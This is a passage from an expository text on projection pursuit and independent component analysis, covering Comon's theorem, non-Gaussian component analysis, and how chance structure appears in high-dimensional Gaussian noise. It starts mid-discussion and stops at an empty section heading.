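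They then ran a search that moves a swarm of candidate views at once. Higher squintability made success more likely, and in their regression the odds of success fell by about 42% with each added dimension. The smoothness of the index made no clear difference, which is unsurprising because the search doesn't use slopes. On data with a hidden pipe, the swarm found clearer views than the standard random search, but both did worse as the dimension rose from 6 to 12.

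Better starting points can make gradient ascent workable. In *Recovering Imbalanced Clusters via Gradient-Based Projection Pursuit*, Eppert, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar run many searches, each starting from the direction of a different data point. If a small cluster contains a share p of the points, its members lie far out along the direction that separates the clusters. The cosine of the angle between a start at one of these members and that direction is about 1/√(dp), compared with 1/√d for a random start. For d = 10,000 and p = 0.04, the cosines are about 0.05 and 0.01.

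They also use a fresh batch of data at every step, so the search can't settle on a peak that exists only in one batch. Their index is the average of max(0, z)², which is 1/2 for any symmetric projection and 1 − p for the one that separates the clusters. They prove that about d²p² points, or 160,000 in the example, are enough, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Their lower bound for fast algorithms is about d^1.5·p, or 40,000 points, and it relies on a standard but unproven way of judging computational difficulty.

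### The beetle data

Jones and Sibson's main example uses six measurements on each of 74 male flea beetles from three species, which they label A, B and C. They searched without using the species labels, starting from each of the first three principal components and scoring directions with the entropy index. With their smoothing, a Gaussian scores about −1.50 on this index.

| Starting view | Score at the start | Score after the search | Species split off |
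|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | −1.44 | −1.35 | B |
| Second principal component | −1.49 | −1.32 | C |
| Third principal component | −1.48 | −1.41 | A, less cleanly |

Each search separated one species from the other two. This agrees with the approximate formula for negentropy, which gives a 2:1 split a higher score than three equal groups. Jones and Sibson concluded that, in data with more clusters, projection pursuit would probably separate them one at a time.

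A scatterplot can show all three species as separate clusters. A two-dimensional version of the moment index was used to score projections onto a plane. The printed scores appear to leave out the constant factor of 1/12, and on that scale three equal clusters with no internal spread would score 3.5. The plane of the first two principal components scores 0.90, hardly more than the average of about 0.7 for a fixed plane in a Gaussian sample of the same size. Without the species labels, the plot shows little obvious structure.

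From that plane, the search reached a view that scores 2.53 and clearly shows three clusters. Only three beetles of species A, near the centre of the plot, are hard to place. For comparison, Jones and Sibson used canonical variates analysis to calculate the plane that best separates the species when the labels are known. That plane scores 2.36 and places those three beetles better, but the two plots are otherwise nearly the same. After one is rotated to match the other, the average squared distance between a beetle's two positions is 0.046, in units where each axis has variance 1.

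The search therefore recovered almost everything the labels would have shown. Radojicic and colleagues cite a more general result by Peña and Prieto, who proved that kurtosis can identify, without labels, the best direction for separating a mixture. On the beetle data, however, the search also found a plane that shows only a few possible outliers but scores 2.40, higher than the plane calculated from the species labels. The index alone would therefore have ranked the two planes in the wrong order for anyone interested in species.

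## When the most non-Gaussian directions are the true sources

A high score shows only that a view is unusual, as the beetle data illustrate. But if the data are linear mixtures of independent sources, the most unusual directions are also the ones that recover the sources. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, gives the standard example of two loudspeakers playing different music in the same room. Two microphones each record a mixture, and the task is to recover both pieces without knowing the mixing weights.

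### The kurtosis of a mixture

Suppose the sources s₁, …, s_d are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the data are x = As, where A is a square matrix of mixing weights. The covariance matrix of x is AAᵀ. Whitening turns this covariance into the identity matrix, so the mixing matrix of the whitened data is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The sources therefore correspond to perpendicular directions in the whitened data.

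Let qᵢ be the cosine of the angle between a direction θ and the direction of source i. The squares of the qᵢ add up to one, and the projection onto θ is q₁s₁ + … + q_d s_d. Fourth cumulants add over independent variables and scale with the fourth power, so the projection has

excess kurtosis = q₁⁴κ₁ + … + q_d⁴κ_d,

where κᵢ is the excess kurtosis of source i. If M is the largest |κᵢ|, then

|Σqᵢ⁴κᵢ| ≤ M Σqᵢ⁴ ≤ M Σqᵢ² = M,

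because qᵢ⁴ is never larger than qᵢ². When M is above zero, the two sides are equal only if one qᵢ is 1 or −1 and the rest are zero. The direction with the largest absolute excess kurtosis is therefore a source.

The table applies the formula to two pairs of sources. The uniform source has an excess kurtosis of −1.2.

| Angle from the first source | Laplace and Laplace | Laplace and uniform |
|---|---|---|
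| 0° | 3 | 3 |
| 30° | 1.88 | 1.61 |
| 45° | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| 51.5° | 1.58 | 0 |
| 60° | 1.88 | −0.49 |
| 90° | 3 | −1.2 |

Sources with smaller kurtosis appear as lower peaks, and there are no other peaks. With tᵢ = qᵢ², the excess kurtosis is Σκᵢtᵢ² and the tᵢ add up to one. Suppose a direction mixes several sources and has positive excess kurtosis. At least one of those sources must then have positive kurtosis. If two do, shifting weight between them changes the excess kurtosis along a parabola that opens upwards, so shifting it at least one way raises the excess kurtosis. If only one does, giving that source more weight raises it. A mixture is therefore never a peak, and the same argument with the signs reversed covers negative excess kurtosis. With exact averages, a search on absolute excess kurtosis thus has no false peaks.

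A search based on excess kurtosis can still miss sources. At 51.5° from the Laplace source, a mixture of a Laplace and a uniform source has zero excess kurtosis, but it isn't Gaussian, since its sixth cumulant is about 3.3. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that a sum of independent variables is Gaussian only if every one of them is. A source can also have zero excess kurtosis itself, as Marriott's three clusters do. If all the sources did, the excess kurtosis would be zero in every direction. Forré uses the same three-point distribution to show that being non-Gaussian is a weaker condition than having non-zero excess kurtosis, and the general theorems need only the weaker condition.

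### Why Gaussian sources defeat the method

The joint density of two Laplace sources has diamond-shaped contours with corners on the source axes. Two uniform sources fill a square whose sides are perpendicular to the axes. Rotating either shape moves its corners, so a search can use the shape's orientation in the data to find the axes.

Two independent standard Gaussians have a density proportional to

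e^(−s₁²/2) · e^(−s₂²/2) = e^(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. The contours are circles, and the cloud looks the same after any rotation. The rotated coordinates are again independent standard Gaussians, so every pair of perpendicular axes is an equally good answer, however many data points there are.

Other clouds, such as the two-size data, also look the same from all sides, but their coordinates are not independent because they share a random size. Radojicic and Nordhausen (2020) point out in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* that the Gaussian is the only such distribution with independent coordinates.

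All the sources can still be identified when only one of them is Gaussian. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains that the ambiguity comes from transformations that mix Gaussian sources with each other, which requires at least two. In whitened data with two Laplace sources and one Gaussian, the Gaussian must lie along the only direction perpendicular to both Laplace directions. With a second Gaussian, the Laplace directions are still identifiable, but the two Gaussians can lie along any pair of perpendicular axes in the remaining plane.

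### Comon's theorem

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined ICA as the search for the linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible. Comon's theorem gives the conditions under which such a search recovers the sources. Garrote-López and Stephenson (2024), in *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis*, state it for whitened data. Let the sources be independent with variance 1, at most one of them Gaussian, and let y be any rotation or reflection of them. The following statements are then equivalent:

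- every pair of coordinates of y is independent;
- all the coordinates of y are jointly independent;
- the coordinates of y are the sources, possibly in a different order and with some signs flipped.

For twenty variables, the means and covariances leave a rotation with 190 free parameters undetermined. Under Comon's assumptions, the independence of the sources determines this rotation, except for the order and signs of the sources.

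Pairwise independence implies mutual independence for linear mixtures of independent sources, but not in general. In the earlier example of ten Gaussian numbers with an even number of negative signs, any nine were independent but all ten together were not.

There is a short proof for two sources with smooth, positive densities. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the logarithms of the two densities. The logarithm of the joint density is ℓ₁(s₁) + ℓ₂(s₂). Now rotate the axes by an angle φ. The new coordinates y₁ and y₂ are independent only if the logarithm of the density is again a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, which means that its mixed second derivative is zero everywhere. By the chain rule, this derivative is

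sin φ · cos φ · (ℓ₂″(s₂) − ℓ₁″(s₁)).

It is zero everywhere if φ is a multiple of 90 degrees, in which case the new axes are the old ones. For any other φ, it is zero everywhere only if ℓ₁″(s₁) equals ℓ₂″(s₂) for every combination of s₁ and s₂, so both must be the same constant. The log densities are then quadratic, so both sources are Gaussian. *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* uses this idea to prove the general theorem directly.

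Comon's own proof relied on a theorem that Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich published independently in the early 1950s. Take two weighted sums of the same independent variables,

L₁ = α₁s₁ + … + αₙsₙ and L₂ = β₁s₁ + … + βₙsₙ.

If L₁ and L₂ are independent, then every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian. Comon's theorem follows, because if the rotated coordinates are independent, a non-Gaussian source can contribute to only one of them. If at most one source is Gaussian, any remaining coordinate must belong to that source.

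For two Laplace sources, the projections at 45 degrees to the source axes are (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. They are uncorrelated but, by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, not independent. Their squares each have a variance of 3.5 and have a covariance of 1.5, so the correlation between the squares is 0.43, compared with zero along the source directions.

The theorem assumes that there are as many sources as dimensions. If there are more sources, the data can still determine the mixing weights under conditions given in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024), but in general no projection isolates a source.

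### Order, sign and scale

Comon's theorem does not determine the order, sign or scale of the sources. Doubling a loudspeaker's volume and halving its mixing weights gives the same recordings, so the volume is not identifiable. Setting every source's variance to 1 fixes the scale, but flipping the signs of a source and its weights still leaves the recordings unchanged. The numbering of the sources is also arbitrary. Ten sources can be ordered and signed in about 3.7 billion ways, all of which describe the same ten axes.

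Knowledge about how the data arose can remove these ambiguities. Suppose one variable affects another, so that X₁ = Z₁ and X₂ = bX₁ + Z₂, where b is not zero and the disturbances Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and non-Gaussian. ICA recovers the combinations X₁ and X₂ − bX₁, in an unknown order and on an unknown scale. Each disturbance must contain its own variable with a coefficient of 1, which fixes the scale. The combination X₁ doesn't contain X₂, so it must be the disturbance of X₁. The other combination must then be the disturbance of X₂, and because it contains X₁, the analyst learns that X₁ affects X₂ and not the reverse. If both disturbances were Gaussian, either direction would fit the data equally well.

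This is the simplest case of LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, which assumes no causal loops and no hidden common causes. *Identification and Inference of Bi-directional Causal Effects in Mendelian Randomization* (2026) uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem for pairs of variables that may affect each other.

### Are mixtures more Gaussian than their parts?

A mixture can be less Gaussian than one of its parts, so the common explanation of ICA, that mixtures are more Gaussian than their parts, is false if taken literally. For example, an even mixture of a Gaussian and a Laplace source has an excess kurtosis of 0.75, while the Gaussian source has 0. The central limit theorem does not rule this out, because it describes only the limit of many variables.

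A weaker statement is true for negentropy, the quantity D that measures how far the entropy falls short of a Gaussian's. For independent variables with variance 1 and weights whose squares add up to one,

D(q₁s₁ + … + q_d s_d) ≤ q₁²D(s₁) + … + q_d²D(s_d).

This is a form of the entropy power inequality, which Claude Shannon put forward in 1948. The right-hand side is a weighted average, so a mixture can be less Gaussian than some of its sources but, as with kurtosis, it cannot be less Gaussian than all of them.

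For identically distributed variables, the approach to the Gaussian never reverses. Artstein, Ball, Barthe and Naor (2004), in *Solution of Shannon's Problem on the Monotonicity of Entropy*, proved that if X₁, X₂, … are independent with the same distribution and finite variance, the entropy of

(X₁ + … + Xₙ)/√n

never falls as n increases. Shannon's inequality had already covered doubling the number of variables, but the step from two variables to three remained unproved for more than fifty years. For uniform variables, D falls from 0.023 for two to 0.0065 for three. The variables must have the same distribution, because adding a Laplace variable to a Gaussian one raises D above zero.

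Neither result carries over to every projection index. Consider a source that takes the values 1.554 and −1.554 with probability 0.207 each, and is otherwise zero. Its average log cosh is 0.375, the same as a Gaussian's, so its score on Hyvärinen and Oja's log-cosh index is zero. An even mixture of two such sources has an average log cosh of about 0.378 and therefore a positive score, so a search using this index would move away from the true directions. This failure requires carefully chosen probabilities, and the mixture's average differs from the Gaussian's by only 0.003, compared with 0.027 for a uniform source. But it shows that the most non-Gaussian directions are the sources only for suitable combinations of index and source.

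### A non-Gaussian subspace

Many data sets have interesting structure without having independent sources. In Gower's whitened triangle of clusters, for example, the excess kurtosis was −1.5 in every direction of the plane. Two independent sources can't produce this, because if each had an excess kurtosis of −1.5, it would be −0.75 in the direction halfway between them.

Non-Gaussian component analysis (NGCA) is designed for such data. *In Search of Non-Gaussian Components of a High-Dimensional Distribution* assumes that the data are the sum of a signal, confined to a subspace of m dimensions, and independent Gaussian noise. The parts of the signal may depend on each other in any way, and the noise may be as large as the signal. The density then has the form

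p(x) = g(Tx) · φ_Γ(x),

where T is a linear map from d dimensions to m, g is an unknown function, and φ_Γ is a Gaussian density with covariance matrix Γ.

Different choices of g, T and Γ can give the same density, so the data don't determine any of the three. They do determine which directions T sends to zero, and these contain only noise. After whitening, the model consists of m coordinates with a non-Gaussian joint distribution and d − m independent standard Gaussians. Rotating the axes within either group gives an equally valid description, so NGCA identifies a subspace but not individual axes within it. If we add 98 dimensions of Gaussian noise to the triangle of clusters, NGCA can identify the plane of the triangle, and a scatterplot of that plane shows the clusters. Radojicic and Nordhausen add that if the signal's components are independent, they are identifiable individually, up to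 order and sign.

The estimation method rests on a property of Gaussian variables. If z is standard Gaussian, then the average of z·h(z) equals the average of h′(z) for any smooth function h that doesn't grow too fast. For whitened data, the vector

β(h) = E[x h(x)] − E[∇h(x)]

therefore has no component along any of the Gaussian directions, and lies in the non-Gaussian subspace. The method estimates this vector for many functions h, some suited to heavy tails and others to light ones, and uses PCA to find the subspace that the vectors span.

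If h(x) = g(wᵀx), this formula is the FastICA update before rescaling. With exact averages, a single FastICA update therefore gives a direction in the non-Gaussian subspace (unless the result is zero), whether or not that subspace contains independent sources.

Radojicic and Nordhausen avoid choosing functions h by comparing two measures of spread. One version uses the matrix E[|x|²xxᵀ] of the whitened data. If the data are a mixture of independent sources, the source directions are eigenvectors of this matrix, with eigenvalues κᵢ + d + 2. No search is needed if the sources all have different kurtosis. But two Laplace sources have the same eigenvalue, so the matrix determines only the plane they span. Gaussian sources all have the eigenvalue d + 2, which separates them from sources with non-zero excess kurtosis.

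Projection pursuit can also find the subspace one direction at a time. In *Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals*, Mukherjee, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar (2023) score each direction by its Wasserstein distance from a Gaussian, which is how far the projected points would have to move to form a Gaussian histogram. Each new direction must be perpendicular to the earlier ones. They prove that, with enough data points per dimension, the chosen directions lie mostly in the non-Gaussian subspace. The guarantee is strongest when all directions in that subspace are about equally far from Gaussian. It also assumes that a program can find the highest-scoring direction, and they leave an efficient way to find it to future work.

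### Dependent sources and curved mixing

An ICA program returns directions for any data, because a continuous score always has a maximum on the sphere. Whether those directions are sources depends on assumptions that the program doesn't check.

In the earlier example where Y is either X or −X, the two diagonal projections each have the same excess kurtosis as a Laplace source, but they are strongly dependent. If they were independent sources, the kurtosis formula would give an excess kurtosis of 1.5 halfway between them, along the X and Y axes, but the actual value there is 0.

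The whitened triangle fails in a different way. The absolute value of its third cumulant peaks along three lines in the plane, at 60 degrees to each other. Independent sources would be perpendicular after whitening, and a plane has at most two mutually perpendicular directions. A program that forces each new direction to be perpendicular to the earlier ones would hide this evidence that the peaks are not independent sources.

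Edge filters for photographs are useful even though varying contrast makes their outputs dependent. An analyst can test for this kind of dependence by checking whether the squares of the recovered projections are correlated.

If the mixing is not linear, even exact independence is not enough to identify the sources. Forré describes a construction by Darmois that turns almost any data into independent variables. For example, if we measure the height and weight of animals, we can replace each height with its percentile among all animals, and each weight with its percentile among animals of the same height. The two percentiles are independent and uniform. Starting with weight instead generally gives a different pair that is also independent and uniform. Neither pair has to correspond to anything that produced the measurements. Methods for non-linear mixing therefore need more information, such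 as the time or experimental condition of each observation, or restrictions on the shape of the mixing function.

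## Non-Gaussian projections that arise by chance

A projection pursuit search always returns a best direction, even when the data are pure Gaussian noise. It fits the direction to the particular points in the sample, so the resulting projection can show an outlier, a cluster or, with enough dimensions, any shape. How non-Gaussian the projection can look depends on the sampling ratio n/d and on the projection index.

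### Each point in its own projection

Jerome Friedman tried projection pursuit on simulated Gaussian data, with an index built from moments up to the sixth. In the discussion of Jones and Sibson's paper, Iain Johnstone reported that the best projection repeatedly showed a neat Gaussian cluster and a single distant outlier. Removing the points furthest from the mean did not solve the problem. Johnstone explained that "each point is an outlier in its own projection".

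Johnstone's example has 100 standard Gaussian points in ten dimensions. If we project them all onto the direction from the origin to one of them, that point's projected value is its distance from the origin, which is typically about 3.2 and exceeds 4 one time in ten. The other 99 points are independent of this direction, so their projections form an ordinary Gaussian sample, whose largest value Johnstone put at around 2.3. The chosen point therefore looks like an outlier, although it comes from the same distribution as the others.

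Friedman called such points pseudo-outliers. In 15 dimensions, about 5% of Gaussian points lie more than 5 units from the origin, whereas a single standard Gaussian variable is that far from zero less than once in a million draws.

The effect on kurtosis follows from a short calculation. With n points in d dimensions, a typical point has length √d. In its own projection it adds d² to the sum of the fourth powers, and therefore d²/n to their average. The other points contribute about 3, as in any Gaussian sample, and the variance rises by only about d/n. When n is much larger than d, the excess kurtosis is therefore close to

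d²/n.

For a million points, this excess kurtosis, roughly d²/n, is about 0.6 in 768 dimensions and 5.3 in 2,304. A search for high kurtosis will find a value at least this high, and it can find a higher one by picking a point unusually far from the origin. The farthest of a million points gives about 0.9 in 768 dimensions and 7 in 2,304. A Laplace source has an excess kurtosis of 3, so in 2,304 dimensions a million points are too few for kurtosis to rank such a source above pure noise. Keeping d²/n below 0.1 takes 5.9 million points in 768 dimensions and 53 million in 2,304.

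Higher moments are more sensitive to a single point. In Johnstone's example, one point adds about 17 to the sixth moment, which is 15 for a Gaussian. Indices that grow slowly with the projected value are much less sensitive. In 2,304 dimensions, a point projected onto its own direction has a log cosh of about 47, which changes the average over a million points by 0.00005. A Laplace source changes that average by 0.036.

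John Tukey suggested pulling distant points inward after whitening, then whitening again. Jones and Sibson agreed that this would lower the scores of pseudo-outliers but doubted that it would stop enough of them from being local maxima. Their doubt seems justified in high dimensions, where all the points of a Gaussian cloud have nearly the same length. The first step shrinks them all by nearly the same factor, and the second whitening undoes the shrinking. Dividing each point by its length removes heavy tails common to all directions, but it fails here for the same reason.

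Jones and Sibson also argued that pseudo-outliers may do little harm even when they score higher than the interesting view, as long as that view is a local maximum, because the analyst can recognise it in the plots. They accepted that many pseudo-outlier maxima would hinder the search, and that an interesting view might not be a local maximum.

### Fitting a histogram to noise

D. L. Banks and G. A. Young pointed out in the same discussion that, for any two data points, some projection places one on top of the other. With more dimensions, a projection can make more points coincide. A direction in d dimensions has d weights, so for any m points, with m less than d, we can choose their projected values and solve m linear equations for the weights. The only restriction is that the direction must have length one.

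Zhang, Ye and Wang (2023), in *A Computational Perspective on Projection Pursuit in High Dimensions*, set out the construction:

1. Choose target values a₁, …, aₘ, for example evenly spaced quantiles of the desired shape.
2. Put the m points into the columns of a matrix X and compute w = X(XᵀX)⁻¹a, the shortest vector that gives those projections.
3. If w is shorter than one, add a vector perpendicular to all m points to bring its length up to one. This leaves their projections unchanged.

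For Gaussian points, the squared length of w is close to (a₁² + … + aₘ²)/(d − m). The construction therefore works if

a₁² + … + aₘ² is less than about d − m.

A direction can be chosen to project a single point almost as far as √d, which produces the pseudo-outlier, or to project many points a shorter distance. In general, m points chosen in advance can all be projected to about c if mc² = d − m. For example, with 10,000 Gaussian points in 1,000 dimensions, some direction projects 100 chosen points to almost exactly 3, since 100 × 3² = 1,000 − 100. The other 9,900 points did not affect the choice of direction, so their projections form an ordinary Gaussian histogram, with only about 13 points above 3. The projection shows a separate cluster containing 1% of the data, even though all the points came from the same Gaussian distribution.

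In *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, Bickel, Kur and Nadler worked out what happens as n and d grow together when the data are standard Gaussian and the true covariance is known.

| Dimensions per point, d/n | Views of pure noise |
|---|---|
| Tends to 0 | All Gaussian |
| Tends to a positive constant | Some non-Gaussian shapes, but not all |
| Tends to infinity | Any distribution |
| Tends to a positive constant, and the direction uses few variables | All Gaussian |

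The construction explains most of the table. When d is far larger than n, the analyst can choose all n projected values, and their squares sum to much less than d. When d = 2n, the condition still allows any shape with mean 0 and variance below 1. When d is smaller than n, the analyst can choose the projected values of only some of the points, and the rest stay Gaussian. The fraction that can be chosen falls to zero as d/n does.

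In the last row, "few" means that the number of non-zero weights is a vanishing fraction of n. Such a direction has too few adjustable weights to fit many points. Searching only these directions gives some protection against chance structure when there are more variables than observations, as in genetics, but only if the real structure also involves few variables. Whitening mixes the variables, so the analyst has to count the non-zero weights on the original variables.

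Bickel, Kur and Nadler point out that changing the projection index does not help when there are many more dimensions than points and no such restriction. Part of their analysis also covers non-Gaussian noise with independent coordinates and light tails.

### The greatest distance from a Gaussian

Montanari and Zhou (2022), in *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, calculated exactly how far the views of Gaussian noise can depart from a standard Gaussian. They used the 2-Wasserstein distance, the root-mean-square movement needed to make the histogram Gaussian. When n and d grow at a fixed ratio n/d, the greatest distance over all limiting views is

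1/√(n/d).

For a million points in 2,304 dimensions, n/d is 434 and the greatest distance of any projection from the standard Gaussian is 0.048. The projection at that distance is itself Gaussian, but its standard deviation is 1.048 instead of 1 because it lies along the direction of largest sample variance. Whitening would remove this difference.

The formula also gives a rough test of whether a non-Gaussian projection could have arisen by chance. A Laplace distribution with variance 1 is about 0.19 away from the Gaussian, and a uniform distribution with the same variance is about 0.21 away. In large samples, no direction in pure noise can produce a Laplace histogram once n/d exceeds about 27, or a uniform one once it exceeds about 22. The true limits may be lower, because the distance is not the only restriction. Montanari and Zhou also showed that when n/d is above 1, no projection of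 noise consists entirely of separate spikes, even if the spikes closely follow a Gaussian, as they do when Gaussian values are rounded to the nearest hundredth. This is consistent with the fact that a direction with d weights cannot force more than d points onto chosen values.

A small Wasserstein distance does not limit kurtosis. Moving one of n points by √d gives a root-mean-square distance of √(d/n), which is the same 0.048, but raises the fourth moment by d²/n, or 5.3. If n and d both double, the distance stays the same and the added kurtosis doubles. Montanari and Zhou's limits are unaffected by any share of the points that shrinks to zero, so a projection with one pseudo-outlier counts as Gaussian in the limit even though its kurtosis grows without bound.

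The distance limits the log-cosh score because log cosh never rises faster than the projection. For whitened data with a million points and 2,304 dimensions, the bound implies that every noise direction shifts the average log cosh by less than 0.01. A Laplace source shifts it by 0.036, well above what noise can produce. In the same data, a search on kurtosis would select a pseudo-outlier over the Laplace source.

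### What fast algorithms can produce from noise

Noise contains some views that no practical program could find. The complete set of views at a fixed sampling ratio is still unknown. Physicists have an indirect formula for it, but no rigorous proof. Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Which exceptional low-dimensional projections of a Gaussian point cloud can be found*, therefore studied the views that a class of iterative algorithms can reach. Huang and colleagues then found the exact set of views that a broad class of stable algorithms can reach. An algorithm is stable in this sense if a small change in the data changes the chosen direction by at most a fixed multiple of that change, however large the dimension. Many gradient-based methods are stable.

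The proof treats the data as if they were revealed gradually, through random noise that fades over time. At each moment, the data revealed so far give a best guess of the direction that the algorithm will finally choose. Projecting the partly revealed points onto this guess gives every point a path that starts at zero. If the algorithm ignored the data, each path would be a random walk with a constant step size, and the end positions would follow a standard Gaussian distribution.

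An algorithm that uses the data can influence these walks. In the simplest case, it uses only the absolute values of the projections and can enlarge or shrink the steps of each walk according to its position. Taking smaller steps for walks near 1 or −1 and larger steps for walks near zero moves the points toward two clusters. Taking larger steps for walks far from zero produces heavy tails.

Steering is limited at every moment: if an ordinary step has size 1, the average squared difference from 1 can be at most d/n. With four points per dimension, the typical difference is therefore at most 0.5. Enlarging every step to 1.5 gives a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.5, the same as the view along the direction of largest sample variance. This limit is stricter than one on the total movement, because an algorithm that steers less early on cannot exceed the limit later to make up for it.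 Huang and colleagues proved that stable algorithms cannot reach any histogram outside these limits, and constructed algorithms that reach every histogram within them.

They suggest that views outside this set point to real structure. This reasoning holds for a program of this kind, because if the program returns such a view, its input is very unlikely to be pure noise. But an exhaustive search might find such a view in noise, and the theorem covers only large samples from a standard Gaussian. The test is also insensitive to single points. An algorithm that always returns the direction of the first data point is stable, and its view counts as Gaussian in the limit, so high kurtosis alone does not place a view outside the set.

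### Recovering a real direction

With enough points per dimension, a search can distinguish a truly non-Gaussian direction from one that only looks non-Gaussian by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues proved that, for whitened data with light tails, the Wasserstein distance from a Gaussian measured in the sample is close to the true distance in every direction at once. A direction with a clearly large sample distance must then be non-Gaussian in the population too. The required n/d depends on the desired accuracy and on the tails.

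Their guarantee about the direction itself is weaker when the signal occupies several dimensions. If the signal's most non-Gaussian direction is at a distance of 0.64 from the Gaussian, its least non-Gaussian direction is at 0.60, and everything else is exactly Gaussian, the bound allows the recovered directions to lie up to about 44 degrees outside the signal subspace. If the least non-Gaussian direction is at 0.63, the bound falls to about 21 degrees. This loss does not occur when there is only one hidden direction.

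Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, examined how irrelevant dimensions harm a search for two clusters. Their search minimises kurtosis, which suits clusters of equal size. The clusters differ only within a signal subspace, and all the perpendicular dimensions contain independent Gaussian noise. Adding noise dimensions removes no information, so an ideal classifier that knew the model would perform just as well, but the search gets worse because it has more wrong directions to try.

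If n is even and there are enough noise dimensions (about as many as there are points), some direction of pure noise projects half of the points to one value and half to another, so it appears to separate two clusters perfectly. The sample excess kurtosis is then −2, the lowest possible value, although the true value is 0 and the direction is perpendicular to the real non-Gaussian one. Spurious minima also occur with fewer noise dimensions, and they deepen as the number of dimensions grows.

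Restricting the search to the signal subspace removes these minima. This loses nothing when the analyst is looking for negative kurtosis, because adding independent Gaussian noise to a projection always brings its excess kurtosis closer to zero. The physics of a measuring instrument may determine the subspace. Otherwise the analyst has to estimate it, for instance with PCA, which works here because the separation between the clusters adds variance. (Grozavescu and Girolami whiten only the noise, so this extra variance remains visible.)

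They compared the two approaches by varying the gain, which is how strongly the measurements transmit the separation between the clusters. The variance clue grows with the square of the gain and the kurtosis clue with its fourth power. Sampling error is of order √(d/n) for the variance and √(s/n) for the kurtosis, where s is the number of dimensions searched. The smallest gain at which each method works should therefore be proportional to (d/n)^(1/4) for PCA and to (s/n)^(1/8) for a kurtosis search in a known subspace. For fixed s, the ratio of the kurtosis threshold to the PCA threshold is proportional to (n/d²)^(1/8).

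| Dimensions, d | Points, n | n/d² | Gain needed by PCA | Gain needed by kurtosis search in the known subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 0.004 | 2.20 | 0.92 |
| 128 | 4,096 | 0.25 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| 32 | 262,144 | 256 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

Knowing the subspace helps most when data are scarce relative to the number of dimensions. With plenty of data, PCA can detect weaker signals than even a kurtosis search that starts with the right subspace. Across 11 combinations of n and d, the measured exponent was 0.156, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.118 to 0.174, which includes the predicted 0.125.

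Other parts of the prediction were less accurate. When s varied from 2 to 32, the kurtosis threshold rose with an exponent of 0.325, not the predicted 0.125. The two methods were equally good at about n = 0.6d², but changing the required accuracy moved this point by a factor of four, and giving a different direction the largest variance moved it by a factor of about a hundred. Grozavescu and Girolami therefore describe the result as an empirically supported scaling, not a proved law. The result also largely disappeared when they measured prediction error instead of the accuracy of the direction.

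### Signals that are present but hard to find

PCA doesn't help if the hidden direction has the same variance as the noise. Eppert and colleagues explain that in that case, a number of points roughly proportional to d is usually enough to confirm that a given direction is interesting, but finding one in a reasonable time takes many more points. For two equal clusters, the methods they cite need about d² points.

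Theorists study this gap through a simple test based on non-Gaussian component analysis. The task is to decide whether the data are standard Gaussian in every direction, or follow some other distribution A along one hidden direction while remaining standard Gaussian in all perpendicular ones.

With too few points, the task is impossible even for a program with unlimited time. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) shows that no test is reliable if A has mean zero and its chi-squared divergence from the standard Gaussian density φ, ∫A²/φ − 1, is below about d/(8n). For a uniform distribution with variance 1, the divergence is 0.33. In 1,000 dimensions, any test based on 380 points therefore has false-alarm and miss rates that add up to nearly 20% or more.

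Fast algorithms usually need far more points than this, and the number depends on how many moments A shares with a Gaussian. If the first m moments match, the first useful information is in the moments of order m + 1. There are about d^(m+1) of these, each with sampling error. Standard methods arrange them in a matrix and look for its strongest direction, which takes about d^((m+1)/2) points, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

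| Distribution along the hidden direction | Matching moments, m | Points for standard fast methods | For d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unequal clusters | 2 | d^1.5 | 32,000 |
| Uniform, or two equal clusters | 3 | d² | 1 million |
| Marriott's three clusters, weighted 1:4:1 | 5 | d³ | 1 billion |

Statistical-query lower bounds suggest that this difficulty extends beyond the standard methods. A statistical-query algorithm has no access to individual data points, only to averages of functions it selects, possibly with small errors. Many ordinary methods, including gradient ascent on a projection index, can work this way. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) restates the known result that the hidden-direction problem is hard for such algorithms when A matches many Gaussian moments.

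The reason is closely related to the Diaconis–Freedman effect. The algorithm has to choose its functions without knowing the hidden direction. For any function it chooses, the average is almost the same as in pure noise for nearly every possible hidden direction. The algorithm therefore needs either an enormous number of queries or extremely accurate answers, which require many data points.

These lower bounds require no unproved assumptions, but they apply only to statistical-query algorithms. Researchers still relied on them in 2026. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026), for example, calls the hidden-direction problem a standard benchmark for computational hardness and credits the original bound to a 2017 paper.

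A related approach studies what low-degree polynomials can detect. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) calls this approach "remarkably predictive", but notes that nobody has stated a precise conjecture about when the failure of these polynomials implies that a problem is hard. The known wrong predictions generally involve problems with special algebraic structure or a lattice (a regular grid of points).

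Two perfectly sharp clusters show how a lattice can help. Suppose every point projects to exactly 1 or −1 along the hidden direction. Any d + 1 points in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation,

c₁x₁ + … + c_(d+1)x_(d+1) = 0,

and we can calculate the coefficients from the data. Projecting both sides onto the hidden direction gives c₁s₁ + … + c_(d+1)s_(d+1) = 0, where each s is an unknown 1 or −1. Lattice reduction, a fast method for finding small whole-number solutions to such equations, can recover the signs, up to a reversal of all of them. Linear equations then give the direction. This takes d + 1 points instead of about d², but it relies on the projections being almost perfectly exact. Ordinary measurement noise ruins it, so it is of little use for real data.

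A search that finds no structure is weak evidence that none exists. With 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 points, the data may contain two equal clusters that an exhaustive search could find but no known practical method would.

### Checking a view against noise

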